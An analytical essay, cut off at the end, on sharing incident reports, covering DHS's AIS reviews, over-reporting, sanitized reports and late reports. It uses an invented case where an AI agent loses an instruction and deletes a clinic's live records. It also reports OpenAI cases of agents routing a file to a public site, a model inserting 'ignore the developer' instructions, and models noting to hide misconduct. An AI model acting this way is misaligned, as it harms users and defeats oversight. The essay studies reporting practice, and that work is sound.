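The longest public record of this problem concerns Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free, voluntary program that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched in March 2016. Companies and government agencies connect their computers to it, receive a stream of indicators, and can send their own. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, now runs it. The law behind the program, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, required regular reviews by inspectors general, so the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) has examined AIS five times.

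The earliest review, DHS OIG's *Biennial Report on DHS' Implementation of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2017), found that the department emphasized "timeliness, velocity, and volume". It had issued 513,639 unclassified indicators by June 2017. But AIS automatically filled in a fixed set of data fields, so an indicator could arrive without any account of the incident it came from, the attackers' methods or the remedy. Recipients often did not know whether to act on an indicator or just note it.

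One agency told the inspectors that it received 11,447 indicators in 2016 and found two or three of them to be malicious and related to incidents, or at best about one in 3,800. Other participants complained of repeated indicators and of false positives, which are harmless things flagged as threats. A false positive is worse than a trivial contribution because it is untrue, but the reader has to do the same work to identify either.

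A government analyst said that reviewing a single indicator could take him up to an hour. At that rate, one person would need nearly six years to review all 11,447 indicators, so nobody would spend that long on each. Even at a minute each, the agency would have spent about 190 hours to find two or three that mattered.

The department also had a smaller program, the Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program (CISCP), in which analysts read what companies sent and asked them for details. DHS OIG found that CISCP gave recipients more of the context they needed. AIS could pass on far more indicators because nobody had to follow up with companies.

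### Who sent the indicators

Only 2 of 188 participants sent anything through AIS in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). Those nine, together with government analysts and commercial sources, supplied all 4.4 million indicators that AIS shared in 2018.

The inspectors also asked 17 participants about quality. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response, and six had to add information from other sources. Five called the program effective or helpful. Two years later, the eight participants interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) generally made the same complaint about context. Some private companies had received indicators for things known to be safe, and CISA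 had to improve the list it used to screen these out. A company that automatically blocks a safe address cuts off legitimate traffic.

The 2020 review treated the shortage of senders as the main obstacle to better information. More senders would presumably have reported a wider range of attacks, but another hundred companies filling in the same few fields would not have supplied the missing background.

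### The fall and the rise

AIS then shrank from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, according to the inspector general's 2024 review, as reported in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA had no strategy for recruiting participants that would send data, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explanation. The inspectors tried but failed to interview the agency's senior leaders about the decision.

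The yearly figures in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) show how far the two declines were connected. The counts include defensive measures, which are ways to detect or block a threat.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
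| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2021 AIS lost half its participants, but the volume of items shared fell by only 18%. In 2022 it lost 15 more, a tenth of those remaining, and volume fell by 92%. Nearly all of the second drop came from the departure of one federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million items. According to The Record, the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS. The 93% fall over the two years is therefore almost no evidence of whether the other participants had become less willing to share.

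The 2020 count, the starting point for the 93%, is also uncertain. When DHS OIG tried to check it, CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor to run the query. The inspectors received contradictory documents and could not trace the total to its sources.

Volume recovered in 2024 for an equally narrow reason. One private participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March, increased the official total almost tenfold. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so these were not one company's findings, and it may well be a generous contributor. The inspectors did not report whether the indicators were any good.

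Even that total overstates the change, because it adds the public and federal collections together and the same indicator can appear in both. The platform added more than 4 million items to each collection, most likely the same ones. Without the platform, the public collection would have held roughly 545,000 items in 2024, up from about 514,000 the year before. Meanwhile, the CISCP collection, for which analysts had once asked companies for details, fell from about 13,800 items to 6,200.

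According to a commentary from SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, the inspector general's 2024 criticism of AIS rested mainly on the fall in participants and indicators shared, and on the finding that participation had declined for lack of an outreach strategy. Participants and indicators are the easiest things to count, and the number of indicators had almost returned to its 2020 peak within two years.

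### Whether the participants were free-riding

The AIS reviews show that many indicators were of little use and that most participants sent none, but not that anyone was hiding a finding. Participants could join just to receive data, so those that sent nothing broke no promise. Some may have been sharing through an ISAC or by email. Smaller agencies and companies told the inspectors that they could write a report but lacked the staff and equipment to convert it to the format AIS required.

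The poor quality also had causes unrelated to holding back. A participant with a full account of an attack could fit only part of it into the available fields. CISA delayed an upgrade that would have added more fields because the standards body was late in finishing the technical standards. The manager of AIS had other duties and spent only a fifth of her time on it in 2018, and two contractor positions ended in 2021 when their funding ran out. Some federal bodies told CISA that they lacked the expertise to produce anything original that others would value, and if so, they had no such findings to withhold.

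However, several federal bodies did not want their information to reach the private sector or foreign participants, and some did not want to spend resources preparing it for outsiders. Their reluctance could be free-riding if the information was valuable and took little work to prepare, but the reviews don't give enough detail to judge. Recipients couldn't judge either, because AIS removes the sender's name. A participant that sent thousands of useless indicators would not have hurt its reputation.

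In DHS OIG's latest review, some participants said that AIS was useful for protecting their systems. But only 10 of the 135 participants approached gave feedback. All 10 were private organizations, and participants who had stopped reading the feed were probably less likely to reply. CISA officials said that participants minded the volume less than the difficulty of picking out what applied to their own industry.

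AIS was still running at the time of that review, at an average cost of $1 million a month. CISA had no immediate plan to close it, even if the 2015 Act expired, and intended to make it part of a broader exchange platform. The Act protects companies that share indicators from some legal risks and includes an antitrust exemption (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Congress let the Act lapse in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026, then renewed it to the end of September, and a further stopgap extended it into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

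In late November, the Act was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a defense bill, passed by the House, that would extend the Act through 2035 and require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

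### Rewarding what can be counted

An exchange that wants more reports will be tempted to reward members for the number they send. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why this can backfire. If a job has several parts but the employer can measure only one and pays for it, the employee will do more of that part and less of the others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

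A simple case of their model shows when this happens. Suppose an hour spent sending more reports is worth B₁ to the exchange, an hour spent making reports useful is worth B₂, and each extra hour a member spends on the first takes k hours from the second. If the exchange can count reports exactly but can't measure their usefulness at all, the best reward for an hour spent sending more reports is B₁ − kB₂.

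Say that B₁ is $100 and B₂ is $400. If sending more reports takes no time from making reports useful, k is zero and the exchange should offer the full $100. If each hour spent on sending more reports takes 15 minutes from making them useful, k is 0.25 and the best reward is zero. If it takes 30 minutes, k is 0.5 and the best reward is minus $100, so the exchange should discourage members from sending so many reports.

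How well this applies to an exchange depends on several assumptions, including that the usefulness of reports is much harder to measure than their number. This is largely true, because a reader may learn only weeks later that a warning prevented an attack. But readers can rate the reports they receive, and these ratings would expose a member that sends many reports of little value.

The model also assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same effort. They do when the same three analysts write all of a firm's reports. They hardly compete when a computer sends the indicators, because once a firm has connected its systems, sending another million costs it almost nothing and takes no analyst time. A large automated feed mainly harms its readers, and Holmström and Milgrom's argument doesn't cover that harm.

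Finally, a reward can drive out useful work only if members already do some of it unrewarded. The Swiss managers in Mermoud and colleagues' survey shared a little although no law required it. A quota may therefore do little harm when a member would never have sent anything useful. It may do the most harm when a willing member has limited time and splits what would have been two careful reports into four thin ones.

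Unlike payment per report, a quota stops mattering once a member has met it. A firm that already sends ten good reports a year has no reason to change when the exchange requires four. A low quota is therefore less harmful than a league table of the most active members, which would keep every member under pressure to send more.

AIS does not test the argument for members, because it neither paid them per indicator nor set a quota. The argument fits the agency that ran the program better. The department emphasized speed and volume, and could report growth in participants and indicators while recipients were still asking for context. But staff shortages and late standards may explain the missing context just as well.

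### Whether minor reports add up

The case for collecting minor reports anyway is that some dangers can be seen only across many reports. An odd event that looks like chance at one organization suggests a common cause when several organizations report it.

Suppose a fault in a widely used program gives each of an exchange's 100 members a 4% chance of a harmless malfunction each year, and the exchange's analysts investigate once they have three similar reports. If every affected member reports, the chance of reaching three reports within a year is about 77%. It falls to 32% if only half of them report, and to 8% if only a quarter do. Members who each dismiss their own malfunction as too trivial to report can together leave the fault undiscovered.

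In 2003 the health service in England and Wales set up a very large scheme, the National Reporting and Learning System, through which staff could report anything that had harmed a patient or might have. The National Patient Safety Agency, which ran it, encouraged hospitals to report more and regarded a high rate of reporting as a sign of a good safety culture.

The midazolam warning shows what the system could do. In December 2008 the agency told hospitals that over four years it had received 498 reports of staff prescribing or giving the wrong dose of the sedative. Three of the patients had died. Hospitals were keeping high-strength ampoules where staff needed only the weaker solution, and the agency told them to change their stocks. A nurse whose patient had only slept longer than expected might reasonably have thought the event too small to report.

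Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues analyzed almost 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015). About 70% of the incidents had caused no harm, and 0.9% had caused severe harm or death. Hospitals with higher reporting rates did not have significantly lower death rates or more satisfied patients, although they faced fewer legal claims per bed. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how safe a hospital is, but these findings don't show whether the reports helped hospitals learn.

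Carl Macrae argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that incident reporting systems in health care had helped much less than they should have. He thought health services had borrowed the systems from aviation but misunderstood how airlines use them. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything, then paid more attention to the number of reports than to investigating them, so they collected too many reports and learned too little from them. Airline safety staff use reports to identify new or poorly understood risks, which they then investigate. Macrae also warned against using the number of reports to measure safety, since it depends on what staff notice and choose to report. Reviews of patients' records have found many harmful events that nobody reported.

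Macrae's criticism is compatible with the midazolam case. The 498 reports were useful because each identified the drug and what had gone wrong with the dose, and because someone at the agency looked for the pattern. Without those details, the agency could have learned from the reports only that patients had received the wrong treatment.

More reports can make a pattern harder to find. Suppose an exchange sorts its reports into 1,000 categories, and a new fault adds four reports to one of them. If the exchange receives 500 other reports a year, spread at random, only about two categories will reach four reports by chance, so the fault stands out. If it receives 10,000 others, the average category has ten reports, and the fault raises its category to about 14. Around 135 other categories will reach 14 by chance, so the analysts have little reason to look at the right one. Finer categories would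 help, but they require more detail in each report.

The argument from large numbers therefore supports sending minor reports when they are specific enough to compare and the exchange has people to compare them. It gives little support to sending the bank's 30,000 lines of firewall output, because the other members probably have similar output of their own.

### When a near miss is trivial

An exchange can't just tell members to leave out events that caused no harm, because near misses are among the most valuable things they could report. A near miss is trivial when the other members already know about the danger and it was stopped in the normal way by a safeguard they also have. For example, an AI agent tries to open a forbidden file and is refused, or an employee deletes a fraudulent email.

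A near miss is worth reporting on its own if the danger is new, or if luck prevented the harm. Suppose the agent in the earlier example had discovered that the package service forwarded other traffic, but the test ended before the agent used the connection. It would have harmed no one and broken into nothing, but the other members would still need the report urgently, because their own tests might run long enough for an agent to use the connection. A near miss is also worth reporting on its own if a safeguard only just worked, or if the member had a safeguard that most others lack.

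The sender can't always tell whether a report will be useful. A refused attempt that looks routine to one developer may be the third of its kind in a month, and only the exchange can know that. A member can handle this with little effort by sending full reports of the unusual cases and a monthly count of the routine ones. If a developer's agents usually make about 90 refused attempts a month to reach outside servers and suddenly make 400, the count is more useful than 400 separate reports. The count has to include which model made the attempts and which safeguard stopped them, details that a company's lawyers may want to remove.

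## Sanitized contributions: reports without the details that others need

Companies remove information from almost every incident report before sharing it, a practice called "sanitizing". The term covers removing the reporting company's identity, private information about third parties such as customers or patients, and causal detail. Causal detail means what failed, under which conditions, what the company tried afterwards, and what stopped the harm. Readers can usually do without the company's identity and the private information, but they need the causal detail to protect themselves.

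### One incident, two reports

Suppose an invented developer, Larkhill, sells an AI agent that does office work on its customers' computers. After an accident at a clinic, Larkhill's engineers write this report:

> On 3 March our agent was deleting duplicate records from a test database at the Moss Street Clinic. The clinic's manager, Ana Reyes, had told it at the start to leave the live database alone. After about five hours the agent's working memory filled up, and it replaced its notes with a shorter summary, as we designed it to do, but the summary left out her instruction. The agent moved on to the live database and deleted the appointments of 1,900 patients. Our monitoring software checked each command separately and raised no alarm, because the agent had permission for every one. The agent stopped when it reached a cap on deletions per hour, which the clinic had set for other reasons.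 We then reran the task 20 times with the instruction repeated in the opening message, and the agent still lost it in 7 runs. In another 20 runs we put the instruction in a file that the agent had to reread after every summary, and it never lost it.

Larkhill's lawyers edit the report, and the exchange receives this:

> During the first quarter, an AI agent exceeded its instructions while doing routine maintenance for a customer and changed data that it should have left alone. Existing safeguards limited the effect. We have restored the data and strengthened our controls.

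Everything in the short version is true, but another developer can do very little with it.

| Detail removed | What another developer can no longer decide |
|---|---|
| Larkhill's name | Whether it uses the same agent, and whom to ask for more |
| The names of the clinic and its manager | Nothing about its own systems |
| The summary that lost the instruction | Whether its own agents could have the same fault |
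| The five hours of work beforehand | Which past jobs to check, and how long a test must run |
| The monitor that checked commands one by one | Whether to trust its own monitor |
| The cap on deletions | What to install today, before it has a proper repair |
| The results of the reruns | Which repair to choose |

A developer that reads only the short version might well respond by repeating important instructions, a measure that failed in 7 of Larkhill's 20 runs. It might also test its agents for an hour, find nothing wrong and conclude that it is safe.

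Removing Larkhill's name also causes problems. If Larkhill and the clinic both report the accident anonymously, readers may count two incidents. Larkhill's other customers need to know that they use the agent involved, although Larkhill can warn them itself.

The three kinds of detail also overlap, because describing the cause of an incident can reveal who was involved. Eight of an exchange's 20 members may sell to clinics and six may have agents that summarize their notes, but perhaps only Larkhill does both. A report that mentions both facts would then identify Larkhill. Larkhill can avoid this by leaving out the clinic and keeping the summary, since other developers need to know about the summary but not the type of customer.

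### Good reasons to remove details

Privacy is the most familiar reason for removing details from a report. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat indicators, but it requires them to first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

Legal privilege lets a company withhold its communications with its lawyers, and documents it prepares for a lawsuit, from its opponents in court. A company that shows such a document to outsiders may lose the protection, and it can't always be sure that the document was protected in the first place. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it over a data theft a security firm's report on the theft, partly because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found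 in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often restrict who inside a company may see the findings of a breach investigation and tell the investigators to make no recommendations. The company's engineers may therefore never receive the details that an exchange would want from them.

Competition law forbids rivals to use an exchange to coordinate prices or product plans, so a lawyer may reasonably delete launch dates and sales figures from a report. The law is a weaker reason for deleting technical causes. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. They were not considering AI agents that lose their instructions, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

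Some details could help an attacker if they leaked. Larkhill's report poses little of this risk, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that long jobs can go wrong. An account of how someone deliberately bypassed a safeguard would be far riskier.

Finally, US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so Larkhill has reason not to tell rivals exactly how its agent decides what to put in a summary. The company can admit that a summary left out an instruction without explaining how the agent writes summaries.

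A company that simply prefers not to share can cite any of these reasons, because readers can't see what was removed. "Removed on legal advice" looks the same whether the lawyer struck out a patient's name or the five hours. Even an honest company can't prove that a deletion was necessary without showing what it deleted.

Readers can still learn something from an omission if they know what the company must have known. As with lurking, silence is more suspicious when the silent party is more likely to know something. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives a more general form of this result. Larkhill's records would show which safeguard stopped the agent, so omitting that detail from the report suggests concealment. Omitting why the summary lost the instruction suggests much less, because Larkhill may not know the reason.

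The number of gaps is harder to interpret. When a company starts to hide minor embarrassments as well as serious ones, each gap is more likely to be concealment, but the hidden information is less serious on average. The paper finds that either effect can be stronger.

### When a removal is excessive

A deletion is excessive if a trusted reader of the full report would judge that the company could restore the detail without causing the harm it cites. The reader, who would be sworn to secrecy and have nothing to gain either way, might be an analyst at the exchange or an outside lawyer.

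Larkhill passes this test for the clinic's name, because restoring it would expose the clinic. If Larkhill also deleted the lost instruction and cited trade secrets, that removal would be excessive, because the reader would probably find that rival agents summarize their notes too and that the report contains nothing about Larkhill's own method. The answer is less obvious if Larkhill cites privilege for the reruns, because its lawyers may have commissioned them for a lawsuit, in which case the document reporting them should stay private. But privilege covers documents and conversations, not the underlying facts, so an engineer could probably still tell the exchange that rereading a file worked and repeating the instruction did not.

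When applying the test, the reader should also ask whether a less exact detail would avoid the harm. The exact date of the accident might identify the clinic, which has had to apologize to its patients, while "the first quarter" would not. A duration of "about five hours" is as useful as one given to the minute.

The reader also has to judge the restored report as a whole. The clinic and the summary are harmless alone but together reveal Larkhill's name, so a reader who approved them one at a time would expose the company. When a detail must be removed, the reader has to choose the one the other participants need least.

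Read literally, the test would also let a company justify a deletion that prevents any harm, however small, and a careful lawyer can nearly always think of one. The harm therefore has to exceed what the company would expect a rival to bear. Suppose a detail carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000. The expected cost is $500, which would hardly justify removing a detail that others need.

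Two competent readers may still disagree, most likely about privilege, where the law is unsettled. It seems fair to give the company the benefit of the doubt in a single case, but less so if doubtful cases recur. The answer can also change with time. If Larkhill removes a dangerous detail in March and every other member has repaired the flaw by June, Larkhill no longer has that reason to omit it.

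### The chemical industry's database

For more than two decades, chemical companies have run an exchange in which contributors are asked to report the causes of incidents and names are removed. In 1995 a group of companies asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), for a shared record of fires, explosions, toxic releases and near misses. Vaughan and Kelly report in *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)* that the center adapted software Exxon used for its own accidents. When they wrote, 24 companies were taking part, and only companies that contributed incidents could search the database.

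AIChE's *PSID Tutorial* lists the original form's 13 required fields, which include a full description of the incident, the event that started it, the equipment and chemicals involved, the phase of operation, the lessons learned and the changes the company made. The year and the state or province were optional. The form did not ask for the month, day or city because the designers feared that these would accidentally identify the plant.

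An administrator with long experience in the industry checked whether each account made sense and sent questions back to the company before the center destroyed its records of who had sent the report. The questions had to come first because nobody could trace the report to the company afterward. The drawback is that an engineer who thinks of a new question two years later can't get an answer.

AIChE's *Participation in PSID*, updated in 2024, requires an administrator at the reporting company to approve each incident before it enters the database. The administrator could therefore cut details before anyone neutral sees the report. AIChE also planned a team of volunteers to help companies submit incidents and find their root causes.

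The design has always let companies withhold information in two ways. The field for contributing factors, meaning weaknesses in how the company managed safety, was optional, so a company could report that a pump seal failed during start-up without admitting that it had put off the maintenance. Vaughan and Kelly also state that companies did not have to submit incidents that might end in litigation or "might be otherwise sensitive". Serious accidents are the most likely to end in court, so this exemption may well have kept out some of the worst.

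The database is small for its age. AIChE's *Project Scope* lists over 710 incidents, and Powder & Bulk Solids' *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now* lists more than 830 over more than two decades, or about 40 a year at most. The 26 companies that had joined by the time Vaughan and Kelly's paper appeared could have supplied that many by sending one or two each a year. Exxon's own database already held nearly 10,000 incidents, although it included injuries that merely kept an employee off work. The small total does not prove that companies held back, since the center asked only for incidents with an important lesson. Sepeda, a process safety consultant, defends collecting such incidents and arranging them so that engineers looking for hazards in a plant can quickly find what they need.

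In computer security, the main complaint is that reports leave out causes, as with the recipients of AIS indicators who couldn't tell what to do with them. An opinion column in the security magazine Dark Reading blames the growth of sharing groups. It argues that as a group grows, its members trust one another less, so they stop describing what they learned from their own breaches and send malicious addresses "with little or no context". The column recommends that each company work out in advance what it may legally share, so that its lawyers don't overreact to an incident.

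Mohaisen and colleagues likewise suspect that context is often as important as the indicators, and point out that the usual way to protect privacy, collecting and sharing as little as possible, makes it harder to trace an attack. They call this a conjecture, and neither they nor the column measured how much context members remove.

### Reporting successes and leaving out failures

A company can also sanitize its contributions by choosing which incidents to report. Larkhill might send full accounts of every time its safeguards worked and nothing about the times they didn't. In *News Management and the Value of Firms*, Shin (1994) studied companies that do this to investors. They don't lie, but they choose which news to release. Shin developed the idea into a fuller model in *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003). He returned to the model in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (2006), where he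 called disclosing every success and no failure the "sanitization strategy".

In the model, a company has several projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. When the manager has to report, he knows each project's outcome with probability θ. He can prove or withhold the outcomes he knows, but he can't invent any. He wants the highest possible share price.

Suppose investors believed that the manager disclosed everything. They would take any project he didn't mention to be unfinished, and value it at the average for unfinished projects. He could then raise the share price by keeping quiet about a failure, so he would not disclose everything after all. Investors foresee this and mark down whatever he leaves out. They put the chance that an undisclosed project will succeed at

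q = (r − θr) ÷ (1 − θr).

The top of the fraction is the chance that a project succeeds without the manager knowing yet, and the bottom is the chance that he doesn't disclose it. With 100 projects and r and θ both at one half, the manager typically knows of 25 successes, which he discloses, and 25 failures, which he hides. The other 50 projects are unfinished, and 25 of them will succeed. Investors therefore see 75 undisclosed projects, of which 25 will succeed, so q is one third, compared with the one half they would assume if they trusted him. If the manager knows 90% of the outcomes, q falls to about 9%.

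Much of this applies to an exchange. Members can often prove what they report by attaching records, they gain from looking competent, and nobody else knows how much they have found. Larkhill's rivals would be wise to assume that its safeguards fail more often than its reports suggest.

But the investors' remedy is of little use to developers. An investor needs only the right average price and can get it by marking down all 75 projects, without knowing which 25 have failed. A developer that marks down Larkhill's safety record still doesn't know that a summary can omit an instruction, so it can't fix the fault. Calculating the markdown also requires r and θ, which an exchange seldom knows.

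Other assumptions fit less well. In the model, all outcomes eventually become public, but a near miss that a company hides may never come to light. The model's manager also reports under the company's name. An anonymous report can't improve the sender's standing with other members, so a member of an anonymous exchange has less reason to pick flattering incidents. Some companies may prefer to hide their successes. Larkhill, for example, could admit the accident but keep the repair to itself as an advantage over its rivals. Shin describes the strategy as a "caricature" of how managers use their discretion, and notes that the model also has more complicated solutions.

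An exchange is more likely to notice missing details when two members report the same event. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considered an arbitrator who must rely on what a plaintiff and a defendant each choose to submit. If the clinic also belonged to the exchange, it would have good reason to report that Larkhill's monitor raised no alarm. Most near misses inside a developer's own test systems have no second party who could report them.

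### OpenAI's misalignment reports

In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish its failures routinely, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Any employee can propose a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behavior and what it will do in response. Investigators also assess what they still don't know and whether the behavior affected anyone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

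At least some of the first reports contain causal detail. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes agents that were building a spreadsheet together and uploaded it to a public website because a faulty configuration kept them from opening one another's files. OpenAI fixed the configuration and later switched off live internet access during training. Another developer could use this account to check its own systems for the same fault.

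In a different case, an unreleased model put unrelated instructions into 27 of its own summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI published the case even though it could not explain the behavior. Readers at least know that the company doesn't know the cause, whereas a report that left the cause out would not have let them tell whether it did.

The six reports don't fit the sanitization strategy, since all of them describe failures, but they are still a selection. According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI warned that they are individual cases and don't show how often such behavior occurs. OpenAI did give rates for one kind of behavior. Models' instructions to themselves to hide mistakes or misconduct appeared in 2.15% of the summaries that OpenAI monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% of those from its later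 model GPT-6 Astra. But outsiders don't know how many cases employees propose, or why some go unpublished.

The framework also governs publication, so its reports have to be safe for anyone to read, including attackers. A confidential exchange could ask for more detail. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no explicit standard for what such reports should contain and said it would work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria.

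### Ways to check what is missing

The most direct remedy is to let a neutral analyst see the full report and act as the trusted reader that the test for excess requires. Larkhill would send its engineers' version to the exchange, and the analyst would remove the names, question any further deletions the lawyers asked for, and pass on the rest.

This works only if the company sends the analyst everything, and a company that doesn't trust the analyst will delete details before sending the report. The exchange would also hold many companies' unedited failure reports in one place, which would attract thieves, and a court might demand the reports. The chemical industry's center avoids part of that risk by destroying the records that identify senders. Showing a privileged document to an analyst might also end the privilege, unless a law preserves it.

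Analysts are expensive, so an exchange might ask to see the full versions of only some reports. If it picks one report in ten at random and a company deletes too much from ten reports a year, the analysts have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of those ten. If the company deletes too much from only one report a year, the chance is 10%.

An easier method is to require a few causal fields and a reason for every blank. Larkhill would have to report what failed, under which conditions, what it tried and what stopped the harm, or mark the field "unknown", "does not apply" or "withheld". For a withheld field, it would also have to give the ground for withholding and the date it expects that ground to lapse. To hide a known cause under "unknown", the company would have to lie, which its lawyers may dislike more than disclosure.

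The reasons would also show patterns. Suppose comparable members withhold the cause in 20% of their reports. An honest member that files ten reports would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of withholding the cause in eight or more, so a member that did would need to explain why. With three reports the comparison is nearly useless, because an honest member would withhold the cause in at least two of them about 10% of the time. A member may also have more to withhold than its peers, for instance because all its customers are hospitals.

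A company can fill in every required field without saying anything useful, for example by entering "configuration issue" for what failed and "staff reminded of procedures" for lessons learned. Each extra field also adds work, and the Swiss managers who found sharing laborious shared less. Four fields about causes may be about the most a small company will tolerate.

Cryptography offers a way to learn from data that nobody else ever sees. Suppose three companies want to know how many accidents they have had altogether, but none will reveal its own number. The true numbers are 4, 7 and 1. Each company splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others:

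| | Part for company A | Part for company B | Part for company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 | 10 | −9 | 3 |
| B splits 7 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| C splits 1 | −5 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum that each announces | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The three sums add up to 12, the correct total, and no company can work out another's number from the parts it received and the sums. In practice the companies would draw the parts from a much larger range.

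SCRAM, a project at MIT, uses a more powerful technique that calculates with encrypted data. Leo de Castro, Andrew Lo and colleagues described a trial with six large companies in *SCRAM* (2020). The system calculated how many companies had adopted each of 171 security measures, and linked the financial losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. No company had to reveal its losses or weaknesses to the others.

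The results can show members which kinds of failure cost the most, which helps them decide where to spend money. But nobody can inspect the encrypted data, so a company can leave out an embarrassing incident or enter a false figure without anyone noticing. The companies also have to agree on their categories before they start, so they could count how often agents dropped an instruction from a summary only if someone had already told them this can happen.

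## Late contributions: reports sent after their value has gone

A report can contain every detail other members need and still arrive too late to help them. Larkhill, the invented developer whose agent deleted a clinic's appointments in March, might wait until November to send the exchange its engineers' full account. By then some members will have had the same accident, and others will have found the fault in their own tests or read about it in the press.

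### How fast a finding loses value

The harm from a late report depends on what happens to the other members before it arrives. A member that has the same accident suffers damage that a prompt report would have prevented. A member that finds the fault itself loses only the effort spent finding it, and one that reads a detailed article about it may lose nothing. In all three cases, the report is worth little to that member when it finally comes.

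Suppose that each day about 6.7% of the members that still need a report stop needing it, for any of these reasons. After 10 days, half of the members that needed it at first no longer do, so its value to the group has halved. A report worth 100 on the day of discovery is worth 100 × 2^(−t/10) after t days.

| Days from discovery to report | Value to the other members |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 66 |
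| 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 0.2 |

Counting reports weights one sent immediately, one sent after 6 days and one sent after 30 days equally. A firm that always waits a month would look as generous as one that always reports on the first day, although its reports give the others an eighth as much value.

In the earlier example of 20 members, a report costs $10,000 to produce and is worth $38,000 to the other 19. If that value halves every 10 days, it drops below $10,000 after about 19 days. A member that has waited that long can truthfully say that its report is no longer worth writing.

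The ten-day half-life is an assumption. Attackers may abandon a malicious address within days, while a design flaw in AI agents may be worth knowing about for a year. If a report of a malicious address starts at a value of 100 and loses half of it every 2 days, it is worth 12.5 when sent after 6 days. If a report of a design flaw starts at the same value and loses half of it every 180 days, it is still worth 89 after 30 days. A single deadline for all findings would be too late for malicious addresses or needlessly strict for design flaws.

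A late report is usually better than none. A member that has kept its network records can search them for an address that attackers stopped using a month ago and find out whether the attackers got in. Analysts can also look for patterns in old reports, as in the midazolam case.

### Discovery, confirmation and sharing

Before an incident reaches the exchange, a member has to discover it, confirm what happened, and share what it knows. Each step takes time, and outsiders often see only the total delay.

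Suppose Larkhill's accident happens on 3 March and the clinic complains on 10 March. The engineers reproduce the fault on 24 March, and the exchange receives their report on 23 April. Larkhill therefore takes 7 days to discover the accident, 14 to confirm the cause and 30 to share it. The exchange hears about the accident 51 days after it happens, and Larkhill's reporting lag, which runs from discovery, is 44 days. But Larkhill withholds the finding for at most 30 days, or about three weeks if writing the report and getting legal approval reasonably takes a week or so.

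Only the time between confirming a failure and sharing it counts as withholding, because slow discovery is a separate fault and confirmation takes work. Engineers may have to recreate the conditions of a failure before they know whether the model, the customer or a faulty log caused it.

However, a member that wants to delay can stretch the time to confirm in ways that look thorough. Larkhill could commission a second review, wait for a supplier to answer its questions, or never formally close the investigation.

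The US Securities and Exchange Commission faced the same problem when it wrote its 2023 rule on cyber incidents. A listed company must disclose a material incident, meaning one that matters to investors, within four business days. But the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, so a company could postpone the deadline by postponing the decision. The rule therefore also requires the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

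A simpler option is for an exchange to start the clock at discovery and accept reports marked "unconfirmed". It can also ask for the dates when an employee first flagged the incident, when the member confirmed it and when the member reported it. A member could lie about these dates, but its logs and messages would show the real ones if anyone ever checked them.

### When waiting is reasonable

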